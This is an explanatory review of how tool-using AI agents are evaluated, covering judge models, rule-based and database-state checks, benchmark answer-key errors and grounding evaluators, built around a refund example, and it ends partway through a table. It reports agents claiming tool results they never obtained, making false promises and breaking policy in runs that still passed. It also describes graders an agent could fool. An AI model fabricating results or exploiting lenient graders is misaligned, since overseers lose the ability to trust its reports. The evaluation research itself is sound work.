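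Much of this is explained by the prompt, which tells the judges that scores "MUST default to 1.0 unless a clear structural violation exists". When Verma and colleagues changed the default to 0.5, alignment rose by 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.6 points for SmolLM3, and by at most one point for the other three agents. They take the small changes for the stronger agents as evidence that task difficulty limits alignment. But stricter scoring also has less room to raise alignment when most of the plan is right. The large changes for the two weakest agents show that the judges could detect many more faults than they reported under the original prompt.

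The fall in alignment from easy to hard requests needs the same correction. Alignment falls for every pair of agent and judge. On average, it drops from 88.9% to 80.9% with a reference and from 90.5% to 78.6% without one, a drop about one and a half times as large. The agents' own accuracy drops further, from 88.9% to 75.5%. A judge that approves everything would show this same drop in alignment, though its behaviour never changes. Without a reference, the real judges' lead over such a judge grows from 1.6 percentage points on easy requests to 3.1 on hard ones.

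Some of the hard requests may also have the wrong reference. Three language models checked a sample of the rewordings, and all three agreed in only 77% of cases that the hard version still called for the same tools.

### When a reference makes the judge worse

A reference helps only some judges. Averaged over the four open-weight agents, it raises the alignment of the judge QwQ-32B from 85.6% to 89.1%, but lowers GPT-5.4's by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. Most of the decline is in the sequence score, where Gemini falls from 80.4% to 64.2%.

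Verma and colleagues suggest that these two judges hold agents to the reference's exact order and mark down equivalent plans that order the steps differently. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rule-based sequence score also requires the exact order, so a judge that did the same should agree with it more closely. Their case studies of Gemini show the opposite mistake. In one, a user asks about the growth of bacteria in a cheese, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life at that temperature, but the agent never calls the tool for shelf life. With the reference, Gemini gives the sequence full marks. Without it, Gemini gives 0.5 because of a duplicate call and still doesn't penalize the missing one.

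A control experiment replaced the correct reference with one from an unrelated workflow. On hard requests, Gemini's alignment was 78.9% with the correct reference, 78.9% with the wrong one and 84.6% with none. QwQ-32B stayed between 84.4% and 84.6% in all three conditions. The researchers conclude that Gemini anchors on any reference regardless of content. But if Gemini had followed the wrong reference, it should have rejected most of the agent's correct calls, and its alignment would have collapsed. A simpler explanation is that Gemini grades more strictly whenever its prompt contains a reference. The prompt wording may contribute, since only the version without a reference includes an instruction to accept any tool that plausibly helps.

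With a correct reference, both judges score about three points lower on hard requests in the control than in the main results for the same agent, and this discrepancy is unresolved. The comparison within the control is still informative about Gemini. The finding that the reference seems to make little difference to QwQ-32B is less secure, because in the main results a correct reference raises its score on the same hard requests by 3.1 points.

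### Rubrics, reasoning and panels

The format of the judge's instructions mattered more than most other settings. Giving Qwen3-32B a separate rubric for each of the four scores, instead of a short free-form instruction, raised its alignment on plans by Llama 3.3 70B by 4.8 to 6.5 points. When QwQ-32B judged SmolLM3, the rubrics raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it slightly on hard ones.

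Changing the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, shifted average alignment by at most 0.6 points. Individual verdicts may still have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Letting QwQ-32B reason before it answered changed alignment by at most 0.3 points in 24 comparisons. The prompt mainly requires the model to compare names and presume full marks, which makes the small effect of reasoning less surprising.

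The six judges together reached 79.5% on hard requests without a reference, about the same as the best single judge, although panels are commonly used to correct the errors of one judge. Without a reference, the judges gave identical scores 92.6% of the time, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.56. With a reference, agreement fell to 79.1% and kappa to 0.42. The higher agreement without a reference mostly reflects a shared tendency to give full marks, so agreement at that level isn't a sign that the judges are right.

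Prometheus-2, an open model from 2024 trained specifically to grade text against rubrics, did far worse than the general-purpose judges. On hard requests its alignment was 57–62%, lower for each of the five agents than that of a judge that approves everything, and its kappa with the other judges was between 0.01 and 0.07. It did worst on parameter structure, at 43.5% with a reference. Training the model to grade prose evidently didn't prepare it to check tool calls, though the comparison isn't quite fair because Prometheus-2 needs its own prompt format and grades from 1 to 5.

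### Names without values

*AgentJudgeBench* is limited as a test of how well judges evaluate arguments, mainly because its parameter score checks only the names, and the prompts forbid judges to assess values. If the shop's agent refunds $90 instead of $38, the call still gets full marks because `amount` is the right name. The agents also planned all their calls before seeing any results, so the test doesn't cover mistakes like misreading an order record. And since the workflows are synthetic, the test can't show which mistakes agents make in a real company.

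A human study largely supports the rule-based scores. People reviewed 120 hard cases, one person per case, and agreed with 92.7% of the 480 scores. They saw each score before judging it, which probably raised the agreement rate. Agreement was lowest for parameter structure, at 82.5%, mainly because the scoring program penalizes extra arguments that the tool's schema allows.

These corrections change which judge looks best. On the 120 cases, QwQ-32B ranks first when measured against the program (82.9%) but third when measured against the human verdicts (74.3%), where GPT-OSS-120B leads with 79.4%. All six judges matched the program's verdicts more closely than the human ones. A team that picks its judge from a leaderboard based on rules may therefore miss the one that best matches its own reviewers.

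### Picking the right call out of two

In tests that include argument values, the judge usually sees a correct call and a wrong one and has to choose between them. Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues at IBM built such a test for *ToolRM* (2025) from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. It has 1,500 requests, and the wrong calls are real mistakes by 25 models. In 650 of the wrong calls, a parameter has the wrong value, such as a player count of 5 when the user asked for 6. Another 403 use the wrong function. All six general-purpose judges tested chose correctly more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

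This is good evidence that models can detect a wrong value, but a live evaluator has a harder task because it must judge a single call without a correct version for comparison. When both versions appear side by side, the difference between 5 and 6 shows which parameter to check.

Results on paired calls also vary widely between sets of tools. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) made a harder test from the same leaderboard. Small models that they had trained to judge tool calls beat Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3 on it. In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) drew 984 pairs from four collections of tool-use tasks and measured how often each judge picked the correct action.

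| Judge model | GTA | ToolTalk | ToolSandbox | Berkeley leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 83.7% | 44.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 70.0% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1% | 86.7% | 75.3% | 40.8% |

On the Berkeley tasks, all three did worse than a coin toss, and one example suggests a reason. A user asks an agent to copy some files into a folder. The copy tool accepts only local names, so the correct action is to change the working directory first. Somebody who knows ordinary file commands would probably choose the wrong action, which is to copy the files by giving their paths.

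The labels may also be part of the problem. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were two of the three models that checked whether the "correct" action in each pair really was better. Yet both then preferred the other action more than half the time, which is worse than chance and suggests a problem with either the labels or the way the cases were presented. But a small Qwen3 model chose correctly in 86.4% of the Berkeley cases after reinforcement learning on other cases from the Berkeley and ToolSandbox sets, so the labels at least follow a pattern that a model can learn.

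That training experiment also tested the same small model on new tools. Before any training, it chose correctly in 63.5% of the GTA cases. After training to imitate the correct choices on the Berkeley and ToolSandbox cases, it scored 38.1% on GTA. The version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct choices after its own reasoning, scored 84.7%. Training a judge on one set of tools can therefore make it less accurate on another, and testing it only on the original tools would not reveal this.

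### Judging one step at a time

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested judge models under conditions closer to those of a live evaluator. It contains 1,000 traces of agents answering questions, searching the web, calling functions and serving customers. Two experts independently labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong, with a kappa of 0.77, and settled disagreements by discussion. Twenty judge models then labelled the same steps without a reference.

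The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, matched the experts on 81.6% of steps. It identified the first wrong step, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of traces. GPT-5.2 scored 70.1% and 58.3% on the same two measures. Developers usually want to find the first error, because later errors often follow from it.

The two models whose verdicts were examined closely both leaned towards "correct". How much this lowers their accuracy depends on how many steps are faulty. By a rough calculation from the published shares, a judge that labels every step correct would match the experts on about 77% of steps in the function-calling tasks, better than GPT-5.2's 71.6% and not far below the best model's 81.8%. In GAIA, a set of difficult research questions where agents fail much more often, the same judge would match the experts on only about 38% of steps, while the best model reached 79.7%.

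Reasoning generally helped in this test. It raised the Gemini model's score for finding the first error from 55.0% to 65.8%. But on the function-calling and customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2's chat version did much better than its reasoning version.

### Correct values that the judge cannot trace

A judge that leans towards approval can still reject many correct arguments. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven judge models on single argument values and grouped the values by source. Some appear word for word in the text the judge receives. Others come from a tool result cut to save space, a default in the tool's schema, or an inference by the agent.

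The researchers set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct values, then compared acceptance across the groups. Every judge accepted correct values less often when it couldn't match them to visible text in the conversation.

| Source of the correct value | Test set | Drop in acceptance, compared with visible values |
|---|---|---|
| A default in the tool's schema | Single requests from IBM's test | 14–51 points |
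| Part of a tool result cut from the judge's input | Multi-step travel tasks | 56–81 points |
| No matching text, for example an inferred value | Financial queries | 23–32 points |

The judges saw only the first 1,000 characters of each tool result, which explains the middle row. In one case, an agent correctly used a car's identification number from a long list of rental offers, but the number appeared at character 2,946, and all four judges whose verdicts the researchers show rejected it. The same could happen at the shop if order 4417 were far down a customer's order history.

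The result for defaults is more troubling because the judges had the necessary information: the schema stated the default, and the researchers had cut nothing. Suppose `issue_refund` had an optional parameter for the payment method, with the customer's original card as the default. The agent fills it in correctly, but the customer never mentioned a card, so the judge is less likely to accept the value. A pre-built evaluator such as Strands Agents', which checks whether each value can be traced to the conversation, might make this error more likely. Defaults in the test were correct about as often as visible values, so there was no statistical reason to trust them less. The financial queries are weaker evidence because only 45% of their values without matching text were correct, compared with 97.5% of visible values.

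Missing evidence can also push a judge towards a wrong value. In a controlled version of the test, the correct value was in a list of eight entries. When it was near the top, the judges scored it above a wrong value in 92–99.9% of comparisons. When the researchers moved it past the point where the list was cut off and left a wrong value visible, this fell to 40–49%, worse than guessing. When three of the judges could read the full list, they scored the correct value higher in at least 98% of comparisons.

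More context helped judges assess argument values that came from earlier tool results, but not values that the agent had to infer. The most effective remedy was to have a separate model first read the whole history, without seeing the agent's value, and write down what the value should be and why. With this reference, the strongest judge, Qwen3.8-27B, ranked correct values above wrong ones in 95.1% of comparisons on the travel tasks, compared with 78.9% with the shortened input and 85.5% with the full history.

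The judge reached 90.3% when it could reason over the full history, a clear gain but smaller than the one from the derived reference. This also helps explain why reasoning made no difference in *AgentJudgeBench*, since comparing argument names takes hardly any steps, while working out an expected value takes several.

A derived reference can mislead a judge if it is wrong. When Ma and colleagues changed the value in a derived reference to a wrong one, acceptance of the correct value fell by 15 to 57 points and acceptance of the wrong value rose by 20 to 58 on the two test sets whose wrong values came from real models. These judges clearly followed the content of the reference, unlike Gemini in the ServiceNow control, possibly because a single stated value is easier to compare than an unrelated plan. The researchers recommend that a person or a check independent of the judge still review high-stakes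 calls. Their language-model judges were open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the larger models that many teams use as judges may be harder to mislead.

Another option is to let the judge look up the evidence itself. *AJ-Bench* (2026) compares judge models with and without tools for inspecting the agent's environment, on tasks involving web search, data systems and office software. Access to tools improved the same model's judgments by about 13 percentage points on average. The benchmark covers whole tasks, not single arguments, but the benefit should be greatest where the trace leaves something out. For example, a judge that can open order 4417 can check the kettle's price even if it was cut from the trace.

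## Are fixed rules more reliable than a judge model?

A rule-based check always gives the same verdict on the same trace, while a judge model may not. But a rule can only compare a run with something people wrote beforehand, such as a schema, an expected call or an expected database state, which may be wrong. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts regraded 496 runs from four public benchmarks of tool use. They found wrong verdicts on 16% of the runs from the two benchmarks that rely mainly on rules, and on 22% of the runs from the two that use judge models. The study covered benchmark graders, not commercial templates, but several products offer the same kinds of rules.

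### What each rule compares

Schema validation, the simplest check, compares the call with the tool's schema and reports formal errors, such as a missing parameter or a value of the wrong type. It needs no expected answer, so it works on live traffic, but it doesn't catch the $90 refund. It can also reject a call that works. If the agent sends the amount as the text "38" and the shop's payment software converts text to numbers, the customer gets the money but the validator still reports an error.

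ServiceNow's *Agentic evaluation run results* describes a check that accepts a tool call only if its parameter names, values and formats are all correct. Code can check the names and most of the formats against a schema, but it needs an expected call to check the values. In an example from Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, the expected call turns off `device_2` but the agent turns off `device_3`. Both device numbers are plausible, so code can detect the mistake only by comparing the two calls.

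Most tasks take several calls, so someone also has to decide how much their number and order may vary. Google's open-source Agent Development Kit (ADK) has three settings for this, which its *Evaluation Criteria* defines as follows.

- Exact matching, the default, allows no missing, extra or reordered calls.
- In-order matching requires every expected call in the expected order, but allows other calls in between.
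- Any-order matching requires every expected call and ignores both the order and any extra calls.

Agents often make tool calls that nobody requested, such as a web search after saving a user's preferences, and skills.sh's *adk eval guide* warns that these runs fail under exact matching. Strands Agents' *Trajectory Evaluator* combines rules with a judge model, which can run the three comparisons as tools before giving its verdict.

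A state check ignores the calls and compares the final database with the expected one. The table applies all these checks to six versions of the kettle refund. The reference is a look-up of order 4417 followed by a refund of $38, and the expected database contains that one refund. Suppose that `issue_refund` accepts an optional note, which the database stores.

| What the agent does | Correct verdict | Schema | Exact | In order | Any order | Database |
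|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again afterwards to confirm the refund | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Adds the note "arrived broken" | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Refunds first and looks up the order afterwards | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Refunds $38 twice | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Refunds $90 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
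| Refunds $38 but promises the money tomorrow | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In-order matching accepts the harmless second look-up, but it also accepts the second refund for the same reason. The database comparison accepts the look-up, which changes nothing, and rejects the second refund. It misses the refund that the agent paid before checking the order, because the end state is the same. Every check that uses a reference wrongly rejects the harmless note unless a developer tells the program to ignore that field. None of the checks catches the false promise, because none examines the answer.

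Google Cloud also offers two partial scores, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference calls that the agent made. In a second example, the agent reads the wrong user's preferences and then sets the living room to 23 degrees, as expected. One of two calls matches, so both scores are 50%. An agent that read the right preferences but set the wrong temperature would also score 50% on both, even though its mistake would leave the room at the wrong temperature.

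### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

The best-known state check is in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that the software company Sierra released in June 2024. An agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop, and a program then compares the final database with an annotated target.

For *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every task by hand at Amazon and found that many of the targets were wrong. One retail task required the agent to exchange an item for the identical item, although policy allows exchanges only for a different option. One airline task required a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy permits this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. Agents that followed the policy failed both tasks. In another task, a booking with no checked bags passed, but the same booking with three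 free checked bags failed.

The researchers estimated that such errors limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one.

Correcting the tasks changed the ranking of the agents. On the original airline tasks, GPT-5 came last of three models with 45.3%, behind Qwen3 (49.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (51.3%). On the corrected tasks it came first with 78.9%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 (72.1%) and Qwen3 (58.5%). Some of the improvement must come from clearer instructions, which made the tasks easier, so better grading can't explain the whole gain.

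Cuadron and colleagues also compared the number of calls in each run with the number in a successful reference run. Each extra or missing call that changes the database reduced the odds of success by 55–96%, depending on the model and domain. For calls that only read data, the reduction was 1–19%. This difference is partly built into the benchmark, because reading data cannot change the final database. It still suggests that a team with limited time should write its strictest rules for refunds, cancellations and other actions that change data.

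Other groups have since acted on these errors. A Princeton University leaderboard lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known problems in *τ-bench (airline, original)*, and offers the other 26 separately as *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Some of the excluded tasks have past dates, which make the requested action impossible. Sierra has also corrected tasks, and its *𝜏³-Bench* credits many of the fixes to outside audits, especially Amazon's, and some to Anthropic. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* dates the corrected version to March 2026.

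Even with correct targets, a check of the final state can pass a run that got there in an unacceptable way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 examine τ-bench runs by three agents for broken policies, false statements, ignored preferences and unanswered questions. Of the runs that the benchmark had passed, 27% to 78% contained at least one such violation, depending on the agent and domain. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 originally scored 68% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61%. When only passes without violations counted, Mistral-Large-3 scored 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 27%.

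The researchers read all 131 flagged passes in the airline domain and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each agent. That is good evidence that the flagged violations are real, but it cannot show how many violations GPT-5 missed. The method also treats all violations as equally serious, so a misstated rule disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does.

### Four benchmarks, regraded by experts

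Vaghasiya and colleagues at CoreThink AI and Stanford University extended this kind of audit to four benchmarks. They used the agent model Kimi-K2.6 for τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, and MiniMax-M2.7 for the other three. Three experts read the complete traces, decided whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted, and resolved their disagreements. The official verdict differed from theirs in 92 of 496 runs (18.5%).

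| Benchmark | Main method of grading | Runs | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Rules: database state and required statements | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, version 4 | Rules: calls and simulated state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | Judge model: facts in the final answer | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | Judge model: the whole trace | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

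The rules did better overall, but the Berkeley rules had a higher error rate than the judge model in MCP-Atlas. With samples of this size, that difference could be due to chance. The benchmarks also have different tasks, so the table doesn't show which method would do better on the same runs. The experts' verdicts are also somewhat uncertain. The audit doesn't report how often the three experts initially disagreed, and they spent about 10.8 minutes per task in total, or less than four minutes each if all three read every trace.

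In τ²-Bench, eight of the 11 errors were sound runs that the benchmark rejected. In one of them, a customer asks to cancel two flight reservations and wants to know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. It makes all five expected tool calls, and the final database matches the target. The run fails because the grader searches the answer for "1628". The extra $920 comes from reservations that the customer asked to cancel, so an agent that misunderstood the question could have passed. (The audit lists this case under retail, although flight reservations belong to the airline tasks.)

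The other three errors were passes that the experts rejected. In one, a customer wants to return two orders, but the agent transfers the customer to a human and never calls the return tool. The expected database also contains no returns, so the run passes. Vaghasiya and colleagues regard this as a reward for doing nothing. They don't explain why the expected database contained no returns, and if the shop's policy forbade them, the transfer may have been correct. A state check can't distinguish an agent that rightly refuses a request from one that gives up, because both leave the database in the same state.

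The Berkeley errors came largely from comparing too much. In a sample of 50 multi-turn tasks, the grader failed 25 runs, 20 of them because the simulated state did not match. In some of these 20, the agent had actually skipped a required action. Others failed because of punctuation, because of fields unrelated to the request, or because grading stopped before the agent corrected its mistake. The audit does not report how many of the 20 failed for each reason.

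### Why two benchmarks chose judges

MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench test agents on tools accessed through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between models and outside software. Both benchmarks avoid fixed rules for good reasons. Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *LiveMCPBench* that the right answer to a question about news or weather changes from day to day, and that several sequences of tool calls may be equally good. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) also cite the effort involved in *MCP-Atlas*. Benchmarks with a custom verification script for each task have stayed below 250 tasks, while MCP-Atlas has 1,000.

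In MCP-Atlas, people list the facts that a correct answer must contain, an average of 4.7 per task. A judge model scores each fact 1, 0.5 or 0, and the run passes if the average is at least 0.75, so an answer that misses one fact out of four can pass. The tool calls do not affect the score, so an agent could also pass by answering correctly from memory.

Bandi and colleagues graded every run with three judge models. The average pass rate was 65.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, 63.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 62.3% with GPT-5.4. Most rankings stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.7 came second, third or fifth depending on the judge. A program that applied a fixed rule to the same answers would have produced a single ranking, but that ranking could still have been wrong.

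LiveMCPBench gives its judge a list of key points (subtasks that the agent must complete). The judge's high error rate in the audit is partly due to how Vaghasiya and colleagues ran it. Mo and colleagues recommend DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. On runs by Claude models, it agreed with people about 79% of the time, and GPT-4.1 Mini did so about 75% of the time. The audit used GPT-4.1 Mini, through a scorer in the evaluation software OpenBench, and found 69% agreement. That scorer has a model write new key points for every run and uses the human-written ones only if that fails.

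New key points may not be the main problem. Mo and colleagues found that most judges agreed with people more often when the key points were written by a model, although DeepSeek-V3 performed best with the human-written ones. But even the benchmark's own figure of 79% implies an error rate of about 21%, close to that of the Berkeley rules.

None of the four benchmarks' teams seems to have replied directly to the audit. Sierra had released corrections months earlier, but it is unclear from the audit whether its copy of τ²-Bench included them. Other researchers are trying to automate such audits. *AgentSuite*, a 2026 conference paper, presents a program that looks for mismatches between a task's request, its tools and its expected answer.

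### Running LiveMCPBench 23 times

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran the same agent through all 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times. It passed between 55 tasks (57.9%) and 73 tasks (76.8%) per run, with a mean pass rate of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. They rightly conclude that a single run is not enough to tell apart agents with close scores. With this standard deviation, two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 15 points about one time in 20.

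It is much less clear that the judge model caused the variation. In every run the agent started again from scratch, the scorer wrote new key points, and the judge graded a new trace. Some variation would occur even with a perfect grader. If each task had a 69.4% chance of passing, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points.

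At that level, 23 runs would typically span about 18 points, close to the 18.9 observed. The gap between 4.7 and 5.4 is also smaller than the uncertainty of an estimate from 23 runs, which is about 0.8 points.

This comparison makes the benchmark look better than it should, because real tasks differ in difficulty and a task that always passes or always fails adds nothing to the variation between runs. A standard deviation of 4.7 points is therefore the most that independent tasks could produce at this pass rate. If 45 tasks always passed, 10 always failed and the other 40 were close to coin tosses, it would be only about 3.3 points. A value of 5.4 suggests either that the result is uncertain on nearly every task or that many tasks succeed and fail together, for example when a web service is down during one run.

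An agent's results can change a lot between attempts even without a judge model. In Cao and colleagues' τ-bench results, GPT-5 attempted each airline task four times. It passed all four attempts on 44% of the tasks and at least one on 74%, so it both passed and failed on 30% of the tasks under the benchmark's own grading. Mistral-Large-3 did so on 44%. The agent and the simulated customer behave differently from one attempt to the next, so fixed rules can correctly give different grades. Measuring how much of the variation in LiveMCPBench comes from the judge would require grading the same saved traces repeatedly, both with fixed key points and with new ones. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe this experiment but did not run it.

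### Tool-Veritas: state first, judge second

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose combining the two methods in their benchmark, Tool-Veritas. After each turn, code checks whether the required changes have happened in a simulated environment, for example whether a file exists or a calendar contains a new event. If a required check fails, the task fails, and a judge model cannot overrule that result. If all the required checks pass, a judge may grade what code cannot easily test, such as whether the agent explained the result properly. If an agent's call returns an error, the agent gets a limited chance to repair it, and the benchmark records repaired successes separately.

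For the kettle refund, code would check that the database contains one refund of $38, and the judge would then read the message to the customer. The judge could catch the promise of money tomorrow, which every rule in the earlier table missed. The database check would prevent the judge from passing a run because of a confident message about a refund that never happened.

In a test with 70 tasks and six agent models, Tool-Veritas's verdicts matched those of human experts in 401 of 420 runs, or 95.5%. In all 19 mismatches, Tool-Veritas rejected a run that the experts had accepted. The experts accepted 365 runs, so an evaluator that passed everything would have reached 86.9% agreement. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.83, which is still strong.

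| Expert verdict | Tool-Veritas fails the run | Tool-Veritas passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Sound | 19 | 346 | 365 |

The test produced no false passes, which is encouraging, but it included only 55 faulty runs. A false-pass rate of about 5% could still produce none in a sample of that size. The test also provides little evidence about the judge model. The code-based checks passed 348 runs and the final verdict passed 346, so the judge can have changed the result in only two cases. The experiment mainly shows that state checks work well when the people who write the tasks also write the checks.

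The comparison with the other benchmarks needs caution mainly because Vaghasiya and colleagues designed the Tool-Veritas tasks themselves and could choose tasks whose results code can observe. They acknowledge that the different tasks and agents rule out a controlled comparison. A fairer test would apply the same approach to the 496 audited runs, or to tasks that another group wrote.

The code that compares two databases would work as well for the insurer as it did for the shop, but somebody would have to write new expected states for insurance claims. Live claims have no expected state, so the insurer could check them only against rules that apply to every case, such as a ban on paying more than the approved amount or on paying for water damage before the surveyor's report arrives. Code would enforce these rules consistently, but an experienced claims handler would first have to tell the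 developers about them.

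## Can an evaluator tell whether an answer rests on what the tools returned?

A database check can confirm that a shop's agent refunded $38, but it doesn't check the agent's message promising that the money will arrive tomorrow. A grounding evaluator compares that message with the tool results. This is fairly easy when the results are short and complete. There is little evidence on specialist text, and an evaluator can have high agreement with people even when it flags different claims than they do.

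### Checking an answer claim by claim

The usual procedure comes from Ragas, an open-source library for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents. As *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) describes it, Ragas lists the claims in an answer, checks whether each one follows from the retrieved text, and calculates

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

An agent's tool results take the place of the retrieved text, and the evaluator must find the relevant result in the trace before it can check a claim.

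Suppose the confirmation from `issue_refund` gives the amount as 3800 cents and the processing time as 120 to 240 hours. The agent writes: "I've refunded $38. The money will arrive within ten days, and you can keep the kettle."

| Claim | Evidence in the trace | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent issued a refund | The tool's confirmation | Supported |
| The amount was $38 | 3800 cents / 100 = $38 | Supported |
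| The money will arrive within ten days | 240 hours / 24 = 10 days | Supported |
| The customer can keep the kettle | None | Unsupported |

The score is 3/4, or 0.75. Two of the supported claims need arithmetic, so searching the tool results for matching text would not verify them. It would find "38" inside "3800" only by luck. Rounding is even harder to check. If the upper limit were 250 hours, or 10.4 days, "about ten days" would be a fair summary, but "within ten days" would promise a deadline the shop might miss.

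How much rounding to allow depends on the domain. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, accepts temperatures within one degree, which is fine for a weather forecast but could miss a patient's fever. Gurram also tested a monitor that stopped any answer containing a number absent from the tool results. By a rough text-matching standard, only 24% of the answers it stopped were wrong, compared with 56% of answers overall, partly because the monitor treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

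How an evaluator combines its verdicts on individual claims can matter as much as how it checks them. An answer with one invented claim among 20 still gets a faithfulness score of 0.95. Arize's *Tool Response Handling* describes a Phoenix evaluator for the use of tool results that fails an answer for any invented detail. In Arize's example, a search returns one restaurant, the agent recommends two, and the evaluator labels the answer "incorrect". The same label also covers wrong conversions, leaked passwords and failure to retry after a temporary error.

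### A faithful report can be false

If the order record wrongly lists the kettle at $48 and the agent tells the customer that it cost $48, the answer is grounded but false. A grounding evaluator should pass it. Finding the mistake requires another source for the price.

A correct tool result can also mislead if the agent requested the wrong record. If an agent looks up order 4471 instead of 4417 and reports the price it finds, that price matches the trace. An evaluator can catch this only by comparing the order number in the call with the one in the customer's message.

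This is one reason to expect grounding scores to predict overall quality poorly. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) compared evaluators from four libraries, including Ragas, with human scores for 96 answers to French business questions at the telecoms company Orange. The faithfulness and hallucination scores correlated only weakly with the human scores. The human graders judged whether answers were factual and relevant, using reference answers that these evaluators weren't given, so the weak correlation isn't evidence that the evaluators measure grounding badly.

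### Four checks instead of a reference text

Gurram built a validator that checks both grounding and correctness without a judge model. The tools are simulations that always return the same result for the same arguments, so code can work out what the agent should have found. The calendar is an exception, and there the validator uses the results the agent received. A run passes only if it passes every check that applies.

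- Tools: the agent ran every required tool, in the right order where order matters.
- Arguments: the values in the executed calls match the request.
- State: the agent made exactly the required changes, if the task called for any.
- Answer: every required value is present, and every date, price, temperature or similar value has support in the correct tool result. Unit conversions and simple calculations such as averages are allowed.

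Gurram applied the validator to 33,583 traces from 13 agent models, on weather, calendar, medical and retail tasks. For seven of the models, two cheaper methods graded the same ordinary runs: a substring rule, which passed an answer if it shared certain words with a reference text, and a majority vote of three judge models, which compared the answer with the same reference.

| Agent model | Runs | Validator | Substring rule | Three judges |
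|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 35 | 77.1% | 54.3% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 306 | 69.3% | 71.2% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 306 | 66.3% | 74.2% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 306 | 56.5% | 60.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 306 | 47.1% | 68.3% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 306 | 32.7% | 52.6% | 28.1% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 306 | 5.6% | 63.4% | 29.4% |

Gemini-2.0-Flash called no tools in 94% of these runs, but the substring rule still passed most of its answers because they mentioned the right city or event.

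The comparison puts the judges at a disadvantage. They did not see the tool results, and the references only described the tasks, with phrases such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so the judges could not tell whether a temperature was right. The figures show what happens when a team grades only final answers. They are little evidence of how well pre-built grounding evaluators work, because those evaluators normally receive the tool results.

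Human annotators had the same problem. Three of them labelled 100 runs using the same uninformative references and agreed closely (kappa 0.88). The validator disagreed with their majority on 18 of the 85 runs it could check. One adjudicator compared these 18 with the correct tool results and found that the validator was right in 16 and that the other two were unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. Human labels for grounding are therefore of little use unless the annotators can see what the tools returned.

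Gurram then changed one argument in the first tool call of a run after the agent had written it, for example by replacing London with Manchester in a weather request. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without such a change, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5% under the validator, rose by only 2.5 percentage points under the three judges, and fell by 3.2 points under the substring rule. When the altered call ran without technical errors, the agent failed two thirds of the tasks it had previously solved. It was rare for an agent to notice the wrong city and repeat the call.

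Two earlier versions of the paper relied on reference-based grading, and Gurram has since withdrawn several of their claims, including one that a monitor reduced hallucination in every model that called tools. The validator has weaknesses too. Gurram developed its rules while looking at some of the same data, and it needed a separate hand-written parser for each of 38 request templates. It also would not work directly on live insurance claims, where the same look-up can return different results on different days.

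### Reporting results from tools that never ran

Some agents describe a tool's result without running any tool. Gurram measured this in all 13 models, using the runs meant for the altered arguments. A fixed rule flagged a run if the agent received no tool output but its answer claimed a result or action that required a tool. A judge model also labelled the runs without a tool call.

| Agent model | Runs | Runs with a tool call | Fabricated, by rule | Fabricated, by judge |
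|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 37% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
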